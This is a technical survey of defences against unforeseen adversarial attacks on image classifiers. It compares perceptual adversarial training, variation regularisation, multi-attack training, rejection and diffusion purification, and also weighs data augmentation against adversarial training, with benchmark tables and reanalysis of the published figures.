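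### Results on five other attacks

All the networks in the table are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100, and the attacks are at medium strength. Union accuracy covers the five attacks from L∞ to ReColorAdv, none of which PAT used in training.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
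| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Self-bounded PAT has more than twice the union accuracy of L2 training. The gain comes from higher accuracy against warping and recolouring, and it is slightly less accurate than L2 training against the other three attacks. Its clean accuracy is 16.5 points lower than that of an undefended network, which has 89.1% clean accuracy and zero union accuracy. The AlexNet-bounded version is the better choice for anyone already using L2 training, because it doubles union accuracy without reducing clean accuracy.

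Self-bounded PAT's lead over L2 training in average accuracy is smaller than the published means imply. Laidlaw and colleagues report a mean accuracy under unseen attacks of 46.4% for PAT and 31.5% for L2 training, but these means cover different attacks. The L2 mean includes that network's 0.5% accuracy under LPA, while the PAT mean excludes LPA because the PAT network was trained on a version of it. Over the four attacks that neither network trained on, the means are 48.6% and 39.2%, which reduces PAT's lead from 15 points to about nine.

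On CIFAR-10, AlexNet-bounded PAT reached a union accuracy of 27.8% over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, although it trained on none of them. The best network trained directly on all four attacks, using whichever caused the highest loss, reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. But the PAT network's clean accuracy was only 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the multi-attack network and 94.8% for an undefended one. Self-bounded PAT is a closer comparison because its clean accuracy was 82.4%, and its union accuracy of 21.9% was only half a point above the multi-attack network's.

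PAT beat training on the test attack itself in two cases. AlexNet-bounded PAT scored 64.5% under StAdv, compared with 53.9% for a network trained on StAdv, and self-bounded PAT scored 71.0% under ReColorAdv, compared with 65.0% for a network trained on ReColorAdv. This is probably because PAT's training used larger warps and colour changes than the test did. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the training budgets for StAdv and ReColorAdv, the specialised networks scored higher than PAT, with 76.1% under StAdv and 81.2% under ReColorAdv.

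PAT's robustness depends heavily on its LPIPS budget. On CIFAR-10, lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.4 in self-bounded training cut union accuracy from 21.9% to 4.9%, mostly because accuracy under StAdv collapsed. The budget also accounts for much of the difference between the two versions of PAT. The test attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, just above the AlexNet training budget of 1.0, whereas their average distance under a self-bounded network was 0.88, well above its budget of 0.5. With an AlexNet budget of 0.7, union accuracy was 16.7%. PAT therefore works best against attacks within or only slightly beyond its LPIPS budget, but a developer can't know in advance how large an unforeseen attack's LPIPS distance will be.

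An independent test supports the Lp figures. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked the released AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 network with AutoAttack's version of PGD and a general-purpose optimiser. When an image counted as an error if either attack succeeded on it, accuracy was 40.5% under L2 attacks and 45.1% under L∞ attacks, close to the original 41.0% and 46.8%. They also warn that different attack methods change images in different patterns, and that training with one distance and one method may protect only against the patterns that combination produces.

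PAT helps somewhat with random corruptions too. Laidlaw and colleagues scored each network by how much its error rises on corrupted images, relative to the rise for AlexNet. On ImageNet-100 the score was 0.55 without adversarial training, 0.41 with L2 training and 0.37 with self-bounded PAT. But PAT was slightly worse than no adversarial training on weather corruptions (0.60 against 0.56).

### A much smaller lead on ImageNet-UA

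Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on their eight core attacks in 2023, using the same 100 classes to save computation.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| L2, budget 18.8 | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| PAT | 75.0 | 26.2 |

PAT leads L2 training by 1.2 points here. The main text of the same paper gives the best Lp-trained network 22.6%, which would make the lead 3.6 points, and doesn't explain the difference. PAT also has higher clean accuracy than the L2-trained network, so it is still the better choice of the two, but a lead of one to four points is far from the doubling that Laidlaw and colleagues reported. (Adding variation regularisation, a separate defence, raised PAT's score to 29.5%.)

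Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. UA2 is an average, and when accuracy is averaged over Laidlaw and colleagues' five attacks, the AlexNet-bounded network led L2 training by only about five points (44.7% to 39.5%). The clean accuracy of 75.0% suggests that Kaufmann and colleagues tested this network rather than the self-bounded one, which had the higher union accuracy.

The choice of attacks probably matters too. PAT's largest gains were against smooth warps and colour shifts, and only one of the eight core attacks, elastic, is a smooth warp. Most of the others draw visible patterns over the picture. Dai and colleagues also found that accuracy under elastic attacks can fall during LPIPS-based training, so PAT may not protect against every warp.

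### LPA still succeeds almost every time

PAT's union accuracy of 32.5% does not include LPA, the attack that PAT was built to resist. LPA with an AlexNet budget of 0.5 cuts the same network's accuracy to 2.4%, and no other ImageNet-100 network in the comparison does better. Union accuracy on ImageNet-100 would therefore be at most 2.4% if it included LPA. The best CIFAR-10 network keeps 9.8% accuracy against LPA.

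LPA's changes are slightly easier to see than those of most other attacks, but this doesn't account for its success. At an LPIPS budget of 0.25, people noticed 14% of LPA's changes, about as many as for medium L2 attacks (12%). When each attack was run against networks trained to resist it, LPA succeeded 76.5% of the time and the L2 attack 59.0%.

It is unclear why PAT fails against its own kind of attack. The change of measuring network may be part of the reason, since the self-bounded classifier was trained with distances based on its own activations but tested with distances based on AlexNet's. When its own activations set the limit in the test, at a roughly comparable budget of 0.25, none of the attacks reduced its accuracy below 39.6%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the AlexNet-bounded classifier was trained and tested with the same distance and scored only 1.6%.

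A weak training attack is a more plausible cause. Fast-LPA runs one search of ten steps, while the test version runs up to five searches of 40 steps each. Search quality matters, because PPGD has the same budget as LPA but leaves the self-bounded network with 29.2% accuracy. Another possible cause is that the LPIPS budget allows more kinds of change than a ResNet-50 can learn to resist at once.

### LPIPS can be fooled too

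LPIPS relies on an ordinary neural network, which has the same weaknesses as an undefended classifier. If LPIPS gives a small distance to a visible change, PAT may train on images whose true label has changed. PAT also never trains on barely visible changes that LPIPS scores as large, so an attacker can use them.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the second problem in *R-LPIPS*. They searched for L∞ changes of at most 0.05 that would raise the LPIPS distance as far as possible, and nearly every ImageNet-100 test image ended up more than 0.5 from its original. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful. A change of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, and people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed L∞ attacks of eight levels in 39% of pairs. Still, the experiment shows that optimised noise can push an image outside PAT's usual budget without changing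 what the image depicts.

Ghazanfari and colleagues' remedy, R-LPIPS, applies adversarial training to the metric. LPIPS normally learns its channel weights from human judgments of which of two distorted copies looks closer to the original image. R-LPIPS learns from the same judgments after an attack has altered one of the copies. They then ran PPGD and LPA with an R-LPIPS budget of 0.5 against the two CIFAR-10 PAT networks. Accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 4.3%, compared with 2.1% to 26.6% under the original attacks.

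This doesn't prove that the new attacks find better-hidden changes. R-LPIPS tends to give smaller distances than LPIPS for the same image, so a budget of 0.5 may allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues looked at examples and judged the changes invisible, but they didn't run a study like Laidlaw and colleagues'. They also didn't train a classifier against R-LPIPS-bounded attacks, which they left to future work.

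### Metrics that resist attack

A perceptual metric can also come with a guarantee that limits how much an attack can change its distances. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a network whose output never moves further than its input, measured by L2 distance, and trained it to imitate DreamSim. DreamSim combines three vision transformers and agrees closely with human judgements, but it is easy to attack. Because LipSim's outputs all have length 1, adding a perturbation δ to one image can change its LipSim distance to another by at most ‖δ‖₂.

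In practice, LipSim's guarantee covers only small changes. When LipSim is used to judge which of two pictures is closer to a third, it can certify that no L2 change to the third picture below a certain size will reverse the answer. That size is the difference between the third picture's distances to the other two, divided by the distance between LipSim's outputs for those two, and it can never exceed 1. L2 attacks on ImageNet classifiers are commonly of size 2 or more.

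The strongest results so far come from Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They took CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, trained its image encoder against L∞ changes of 4/255 on ImageNet, and used the distance between its outputs for two images as a metric. The table shows how often several metrics agreed with people on NIGHTS, a dataset of questions about which of two images is more like a third. The attacks alter the third image, and guessing would give 50% agreement.

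| Metric | No attack | L∞ attack (4/255) | L2 attack (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training raised the CLIP network's agreement with people from 87.2% to 92.3%, even though making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses fine details that carry no meaning for people.

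NIGHTS, however, is a poor guide to how well a metric would suit PAT. Its questions concern properties such as pose, colour and the number of items, whereas PAT needs a metric that reflects whether a person would notice a faint distortion. BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with blur, noise and other distortions, is closer to that task. On BAPPS, the tuned robust CLIP metric agreed with people 74.7% of the time without an attack. Under L∞ attack, its agreement fell to 29.2%, well below guessing, and that of R-LPIPS was 7.0%. A metric based on meaning could also give a small distance to two visibly different pictures of the same object, which would let the training attack make changes that people can easily see.

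These problems remain open in late 2026. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes that image-quality metrics can give conflicting scores for attacked images and that attackers can optimise against them, and it reports nine measures instead of one. Nobody seems to have published a classifier trained with PAT under any of the robust metrics.

### PAT has stayed small

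Laidlaw and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for every PAT network they trained. Self-bounded training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100. The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes as ImageNet-100, so the same training would take roughly 50 days on the same four GPUs.

Later attempts to reduce the computation also used small datasets. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) trains on a carefully chosen subset of the images, and tests this version of PAT only on CIFAR-10 and a 12-class subset of ImageNet. When trained on all the data for comparison, PAT averaged 48.0% and 53.2% accuracy under unseen attacks. A longer version, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022), uses the same two datasets for PAT.

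*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) instead uses RLAT, an approximation that takes less compute and perturbs the network's layers during training. On CIFAR-10, RLAT resisted LPIPS-bounded attacks better than either L2 training or PAT with Fast-LPA. All three methods used the settings that worked best on random corruptions, so PAT might have done better with settings chosen for attacks.

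No one seems to have published a PAT run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on a network larger than a ResNet-50. We therefore don't know whether a bigger network could learn to resist LPA, or whether PAT's small lead on ImageNet-UA would grow with scale.

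## Which other defences are built for attacks not known in advance?

PAT trains a network on a broader attack, which is meant to cover unforeseen ones. Other defences penalise unstable outputs, train on several attacks at once, reject suspicious images, or clean every image before classifying it.

### Penalising unstable features

A network is hard to fool if its internal description of an image barely changes when an attacker alters the image. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), turned this idea into a mathematical bound and a training method called variation regularisation. (Dai and Mahloujifar also worked on MultiRobustBench, the ranking of CIFAR-10 defences described earlier.)

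They split a network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top classifier, which turns that list into class scores. If N(x) is the set of images an attacker may make from x, the variation of h is

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\max_{a,\,b\,\in\,N(x)} \lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert_2\right]$$

Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two altered copies of an image, averaged over all images. For example, the distance between copies with features (3, 1) and (1, 2) is √5, or about 2.2.

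Let S be the threat model used in training and T a larger one that contains it. If L is the average worst-case loss, then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores, and σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features. The bound holds because the worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so their features can't be further apart than the most distant pair in T. Their losses therefore differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

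A developer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T), so the theory also requires an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the training could produce. Small variation under the known attack then guarantees small variation under the unknown one. Dai and colleagues prove that s exists for Lp attacks when the features are a linear function of the pixels that doesn't shrink some directions far more than others. They say it is unclear whether such an s exists for neural networks. None exists if S contains only the original image, because V(h, S) is then zero however unstable the network is.

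The training method adds the variation under S to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{a\,\in\,S(x)} \ell(f(a),y)\right] + \lambda\,V(h,S)$$

PGD estimates the second term by starting from two randomly altered copies of an image and changing both to push their features apart. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments, the features are the network's raw class scores, so σ is 1.

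The bound is too loose to predict much. Dai and colleagues estimated s from a sample of trained networks and applied the bound to a ResNet-18 trained against L∞ changes of 8/255. At twice that budget, the bound was 12.85 and the measured loss was 2.44. With the penalty, the bound was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. In two of their twelve comparisons the measured loss exceeded the bound (1.51 against 1.16 in one case), which cannot happen with a true upper bound. Dai and colleagues probably underestimated the variation, because PGD can miss the most distant pair of copies. The bound also applies to the loss, and a network can reduce its variation by shrinking all its class scores without changing any of its decisions. The case for the penalty therefore depends on measured accuracy.

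| Training | Clean, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | Union, no penalty | Union, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 0.3 | 11.8 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 72.9 | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| L∞, ImageNette | 80.6 | 78.0 | 25.7 | 31.8 |
| PAT, budget 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 2.1 | 24.9 |
| PAT, budget 1.0, CIFAR-10 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 27.8 | 28.8 |

The Lp-trained networks are ResNet-18s and the PAT networks are ResNet-50s. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Union accuracy covers L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The first three rows use a larger L∞ budget than the last two.

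The penalty helps most when PAT uses the smaller LPIPS budget. The network trained this way comes within three points of the union accuracy of ordinary PAT at the larger budget, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher. At the larger budget, the penalty also raises accuracy from 9.8% to 30.8% under LPA, the attack that ordinary PAT fails to resist.

Variation regularisation has a worse trade-off on ImageNet-100. Kaufmann and colleagues found that adding it to PAT raised UA2 by 3.3 points, from 26.2% to 29.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points, from 75.0% to 69.4%. On clean images, the combination is also about two points less accurate than L2 training, so it suits only developers who can accept that loss. Li and colleagues name variation regularisation among a few methods that might do better on unforeseen attacks than their linear forecast.

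The main objection is that making outputs stable under the known attack may do little to make them stable under an unknown one. Dai and colleagues trained a network on ReColorAdv, which changes an image's colours. The penalty raised the network's accuracy under small L∞ attacks from 5.4% to 26.8%, but under StAdv, which warps the image, accuracy rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%.

### Training on several attacks at once

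A more direct approach is to train on a varied set of attacks and hope that the protection extends to other attacks. The training attacks can be combined in several ways. Suppose three attacks on the same photograph produce losses of 0.4, 2.0 and 0.6.

- The maximum strategy trains only on the copy with a loss of 2.0.
- The average strategy trains on all three copies, with a mean loss of 1.0.
- The random strategy picks one attack for each batch of images.

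The maximum and average strategies run every attack at every step, so three attacks take about three times as much computation as one. The random strategy takes about as much computation as a single attack. Its expected loss equals that of the average strategy, but its loss varies more from step to step.

Dai and colleagues compared the maximum strategy with variation regularisation. The maximum strategy trains networks on all the test attacks, so its scores give a rough target for defences against unforeseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 27.2% with the maximum strategy and 11.3% with L2 training plus variation regularisation. The gap was smaller on ImageNette, with 37.3% for the maximum strategy and 31.0% for L∞ training plus variation regularisation. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, variation regularisation did better, with 13.3% against 5.0% for the maximum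 strategy, possibly because 100 passes through the data were too few for the network to learn four attacks.

These scores don't show how well such training protects against attacks outside the set. Kang and colleagues' 2019 experiment, described earlier, suggests little benefit, since adding L∞ attacks to L2 training barely raised the best mUAR. Meta noise generation, a method by Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), seems to do better. It trains a second network to add noise to the training images so that the classifier makes fewer errors under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. The classifier also learns to give consistent predictions for clean, noisy and attacked copies of an image, which resembles the aim of variation regularisation.

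Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 version of their suite, whose core attacks are all outside the Lp family. All the networks below are WideResNet-28-10s, a wider kind of ResNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2, CIFAR-10 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2, budget given as 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| L2, budget 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Meta noise generation | 88.9 | 51.1 |
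| L∞, budget 4/255, with generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

Their main text compares 51.1% with 21.4%, a gain of almost 30 points, and calls the weaker network the best Lp baseline. But the gain is only 11.3 points over the L∞-trained network in the same comparison, which scores 39.8%, and 5.3 points over an L2-trained network elsewhere in the paper. The 21.4% network's real budget was also probably much smaller than 2, because its clean accuracy is almost that of an undefended network (95.8%), while training with an L2 budget of 1 lowers clean accuracy to 82.3%.

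Meta noise generation still beats every Lp-trained network that used no extra data in this comparison, and it has higher clean accuracy than the two closest networks. But ordinary L∞ training on very many generated images does slightly better on both measures. Even adding PixMix, a form of data augmentation, to L∞ training gives 47.4%. The method also adds learned noise and encourages consistent predictions, so it is unclear how much of meta noise generation's gain comes from training on several attacks.

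### Rejecting uncertain inputs

All the defences so far classify every image. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), trains a network to produce low-confidence predictions when someone has tampered with an image, so that a simple rule can reject the image.

During training, an L∞ attack looks for a change δ that makes the network as confident as possible in a wrong class. Ordinary adversarial training would then teach the network to give the true label with full confidence. This method instead mixes the true label with a uniform guess over all K classes:

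$$\text{target} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{r}$$

The exponent r controls how quickly the target confidence falls. Suppose there are ten classes, the budget is eight brightness levels and the attack uses four. With r = 1, λ is 0.5, so the target is 55% for the true class and 5% for each of the others. With r = 10, λ is about 0.001, and the target is almost uniform. When the attack uses the whole budget, the target is exactly 10% for every class.

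This training is meant to keep the network's confidence low when an attacker goes further in the same direction, beyond the training budget, or uses another kind of attack. Ordinary adversarial training teaches no comparable behaviour for images outside the ball. This method's training loss doesn't cover those images either, so low confidence on them is an extrapolation. An attacker who knows about the rule will also look for images that the network gets wrong with high confidence, so a fair test has to use an attack with that goal.

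Accuracy with rejection is not comparable with plain accuracy. Suppose a plain classifier labels 45 of 100 attacked images correctly and 55 wrongly. A second classifier labels 20 correctly and 10 wrongly, and rejects 70. Its plain accuracy is 20%, but its accuracy on the images it accepts is 67%. The attacker fools it only 10% of the time, compared with 55% for the plain classifier, so by that measure it looks much safer, even though it recognises fewer than half as many images. Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. This stops a network from rejecting everything but doesn't limit how many attacked images it rejects.

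Whether a rejection counts as a success depends on the application. A photo service can send doubtful uploads to a human moderator, but an ad blocker must either show or hide each picture. If it shows the pictures its classifier rejects, an advertiser only needs to make the classifier unsure to get an ad through. Rejection also works poorly for visible but harmless changes, such as snow on a picture of a bus, because people can still label the image. A classifier earns no credit under UA2 for rejecting such an image. Dai and colleagues similarly describe their aim as different from rejection, because they want the network to classify images from larger threat models correctly.

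### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Adversarial purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to repair the picture first. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise step by step. Their method, DiffPure, starts by mixing the incoming image x with random noise z:

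$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$$

The time t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α falls from 1 to nearly 0. DiffPure stops adding noise at t = 0.1 for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at that point, so the picture keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels. The attacker's change is small by comparison, at most eight levels per value. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

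Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the object. They also prove a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one, but this doesn't prove that purification removes the attack, because the limit is never smaller than the attacker's own change and is lowest when the method adds no noise.

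Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier is trained on attacked images, so Nie and colleagues argue that the defence needs no knowledge of the attack. Their first results supported this. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had an accuracy of 88.2% on clean images, 70.0% under L∞ attacks, 70.9% under L2 and 55.0% under StAdv. The corresponding figures for self-bounded PAT were 82.4%, 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4%. But in a separate test, the best noise level was t = 0.075 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv, so a defender still has to guess how strong the attack will be. Nie and colleagues also warn that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and can't defend against colour changes.

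### How the measured robustness fell

DiffPure is hard to attack for two reasons that have little to do with how well it cleans images. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, and computing it takes a lot of memory. DiffPure also adds random noise, which changes the gradient on every run. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second equation that reconstructs the gradient, but small numerical errors in the solution can make the gradient inaccurate and weaken the attack.

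Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, gave the attacker a version of the denoising process short enough to differentiate directly, and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure fell from 74.4% with the earlier gradient method to 46.8% with the new one. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, had 75.6% accuracy under an attack that approximates the defence's gradient, but only 24.1% under the new attack. AutoAttack, the usual check on Lp robustness, left DiffPure with 63.6%, so it was unsuitable for a defence with this much randomness.

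*ADBM* (2024) measured 45.8% for DiffPure under L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, down from 71.3% in the original paper and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's evaluation. Adversarially trained networks of the same sizes scored between 65% and 70% in Lee and Kim's tests, so DiffPure went from leading adversarial training on this dataset to trailing it by a wide margin.

Adding purification to adversarial training doesn't reliably improve robustness either. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped, but under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, the accuracy of one adversarially trained network fell from 69.0% without purification to 58.2% with it, and to 53.0% when the purification used more noise.

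Part of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attack that removes the protection of randomness and concluded that the purifiers can't remove the perturbation and mainly stop the attacker from finding an effective direction. Adjusting the amount of noise doesn't solve the problem. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that a short noising process makes gradients easier for the attacker to compute, while a long one lowers accuracy on clean images.

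There is also reason to doubt that the defence works against every attack. Added noise obscures fine detail first, so a smooth change over a large area is more likely to survive it than fine pixel-level changes are.

Researchers were still proposing new diffusion purifiers in 2026, including *TARO* (2026). A high score for a new purifier means little until someone has tested it against an attack designed for it. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purifiers based on image compression, criticises an earlier defence whose improved version was tested only against the attack that had broken the previous version. It notes that defences often prove less robust than reported when they haven't been tested against strong, tailored attacks.

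### What has reached ImageNet?

Among the studies above, only those on diffusion purification used all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Defence | Largest dataset tested | Classifiers on that dataset | Attacks on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT with variation regularisation | ImageNet-100 | ResNet-50 | Eight core ImageNet-UA attacks |
| Meta noise generation | Tiny ImageNet (small pictures, 200 classes) | ResNet-50 | L1, L2 and L∞ |
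| Diffusion purification | Full ImageNet | ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2, DeiT-S | L∞ at 4/255 |

Stutz and colleagues tested confidence-calibrated training on small images such as those in CIFAR-10. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their own attacks on meta noise generation only with CIFAR-10 and left full ImageNet to future work. Meta noise generation and variation regularisation both add computation to adversarial training, which already needs a lot of computation on ImageNet.

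On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure gave 40.9% accuracy under L∞ attack for a ResNet-50, 44.4% for a WideResNet-50-2 and 43.2% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Lee and Kim's stronger attack reduced the ResNet-50 figure to 38.7%, about level with the 39.1% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. A longer attack might well reduce it further, because theirs ran for only 20 steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. The purified network had higher clean accuracy, at 71.5% against 63.9%. Lee and Kim also tried purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, which gave 42.2% under attack.

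None of these classifiers is large. DINOv2 ViT-L, the leader on UA2 in 2023, has more than ten times as many parameters as DeiT-S. Purification would be easy to add to a model of that size because the classifier doesn't need retraining, but every prediction would then require denoising. *DBLP* (2025) calls the repeated denoising steps prohibitively slow and trains a faster purifier. Speed may be the easier problem, since *ADBM* found that DiffPure with a different sampling method kept 41.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with a single denoising step.

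More importantly, both sets of ImageNet results cover only small L∞ changes, so they don't show whether purification helps against the snow, glitch or kaleidoscope attacks in ImageNet-UA. It may not help against kaleidoscope, because that attack adds large coloured polygons that look like part of the picture, and a model that removes fine noise will probably leave them there.

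## Does data augmentation or adversarial training protect better against unseen distortions?

Data augmentation protects better against random distortions, and adversarial training protects better against optimised ones. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, rather than on changes computed against the network. It runs no attack during training, so it needs much less compute than the defences described so far, and it usually has little effect on clean accuracy.

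### How ImageNet-C scores random distortions

The usual test of random distortions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation photographs. These include several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The fog comes from the same diamond-square algorithm as the fog attack in ImageNet-UA, but with random offsets. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, so these distortions are meant to be unseen too.

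Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet. If E(c, s) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(c,s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\text{AlexNet}}(c,s)}$$

For example, if a network's five error rates on fog add up to 200% and AlexNet's add up to 400%, the network's corruption error for fog is 50. The mCE is the mean corruption error over all 15 corruptions, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50. The AugMix paper discussed below reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy, so mCE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

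### What the augmentation methods do to an image

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes three copies of a picture and applies one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing its number of brightness levels. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the result with the original. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 in the original and 80, 140 and 120 in the copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the copies average 106. If the original gets a weight of 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 106, or about 102. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a long chain of operations can ruin it.

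AugMix also adds a term to the training loss:

$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the class probabilities for the original image and two AugMix versions of it. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is zero when all three agree and grows as they differ. The JS loss term resembles variation regularisation, except that the altered copies are random. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, random operations alone cut a WideResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the JS term reduced it to 11.2%.

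*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeepAugment, which sends each picture through a network that normally outputs a similar picture, such as a network that increases resolution. DeepAugment randomly changes that network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their sign. The output shows the same object, but with odd textures and colours that simple operations wouldn't produce.

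Three other methods combine two training images and their labels. Mixup blends the images pixel by pixel. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other, so if a piece of a cat picture covers 30% of a dog picture, the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat. Moex (moment exchange) works inside the network, where it replaces the mean and standard deviation of one image's features with those of the other.

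*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixes training pictures with complex patterns that belong to no class. The patterns are 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images made to strongly activate particular neurons. In up to four rounds, the method combines the training picture with one of these patterns or with an altered copy of the picture itself, by addition or multiplication. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a bird even with a fractal mixed in. All these methods create variety artificially, whereas a large pretraining set can supply it with more real pictures.

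### Optimising the distortions reverses the ranking

Kaufmann and colleagues tested six ResNet-50s with both unoptimised and optimised attacks. Two of the six were the standard and L2-trained networks whose ranking reversed in the earlier comparison. The table adds each network's mCE on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Unoptimised attacks, accuracy (%) | Optimised attacks, UA2 (%) | mCE (lower is better) |
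|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 1.6 | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 | 65.7 |
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 | 61.1 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 | 69.2 |
| L2, budget 5 | 43.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 40.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |

AugMix beats L2 training by about 16 points when the distortions are not optimised, but L2 training beats AugMix by about 10 when they are. A developer who chose a network by its ImageNet-C score would pick DeepAugment, which correctly classifies about 3% of images with optimised distortions.

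The caption of the paper's table says that performance on ImageNet-C correlates with performance on the optimised attacks, but the main text says it correlates with performance on the unoptimised ones. The numbers support the main text. Across the six networks, the correlation between mCE and accuracy is −0.93 for unoptimised attacks and +0.82 for optimised attacks. A lower mCE is better, so networks that do well on ImageNet-C tend to do well on the unoptimised attacks and badly on the optimised ones. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the two adversarially trained networks and the other four, so it is little help in ranking two augmentation methods.

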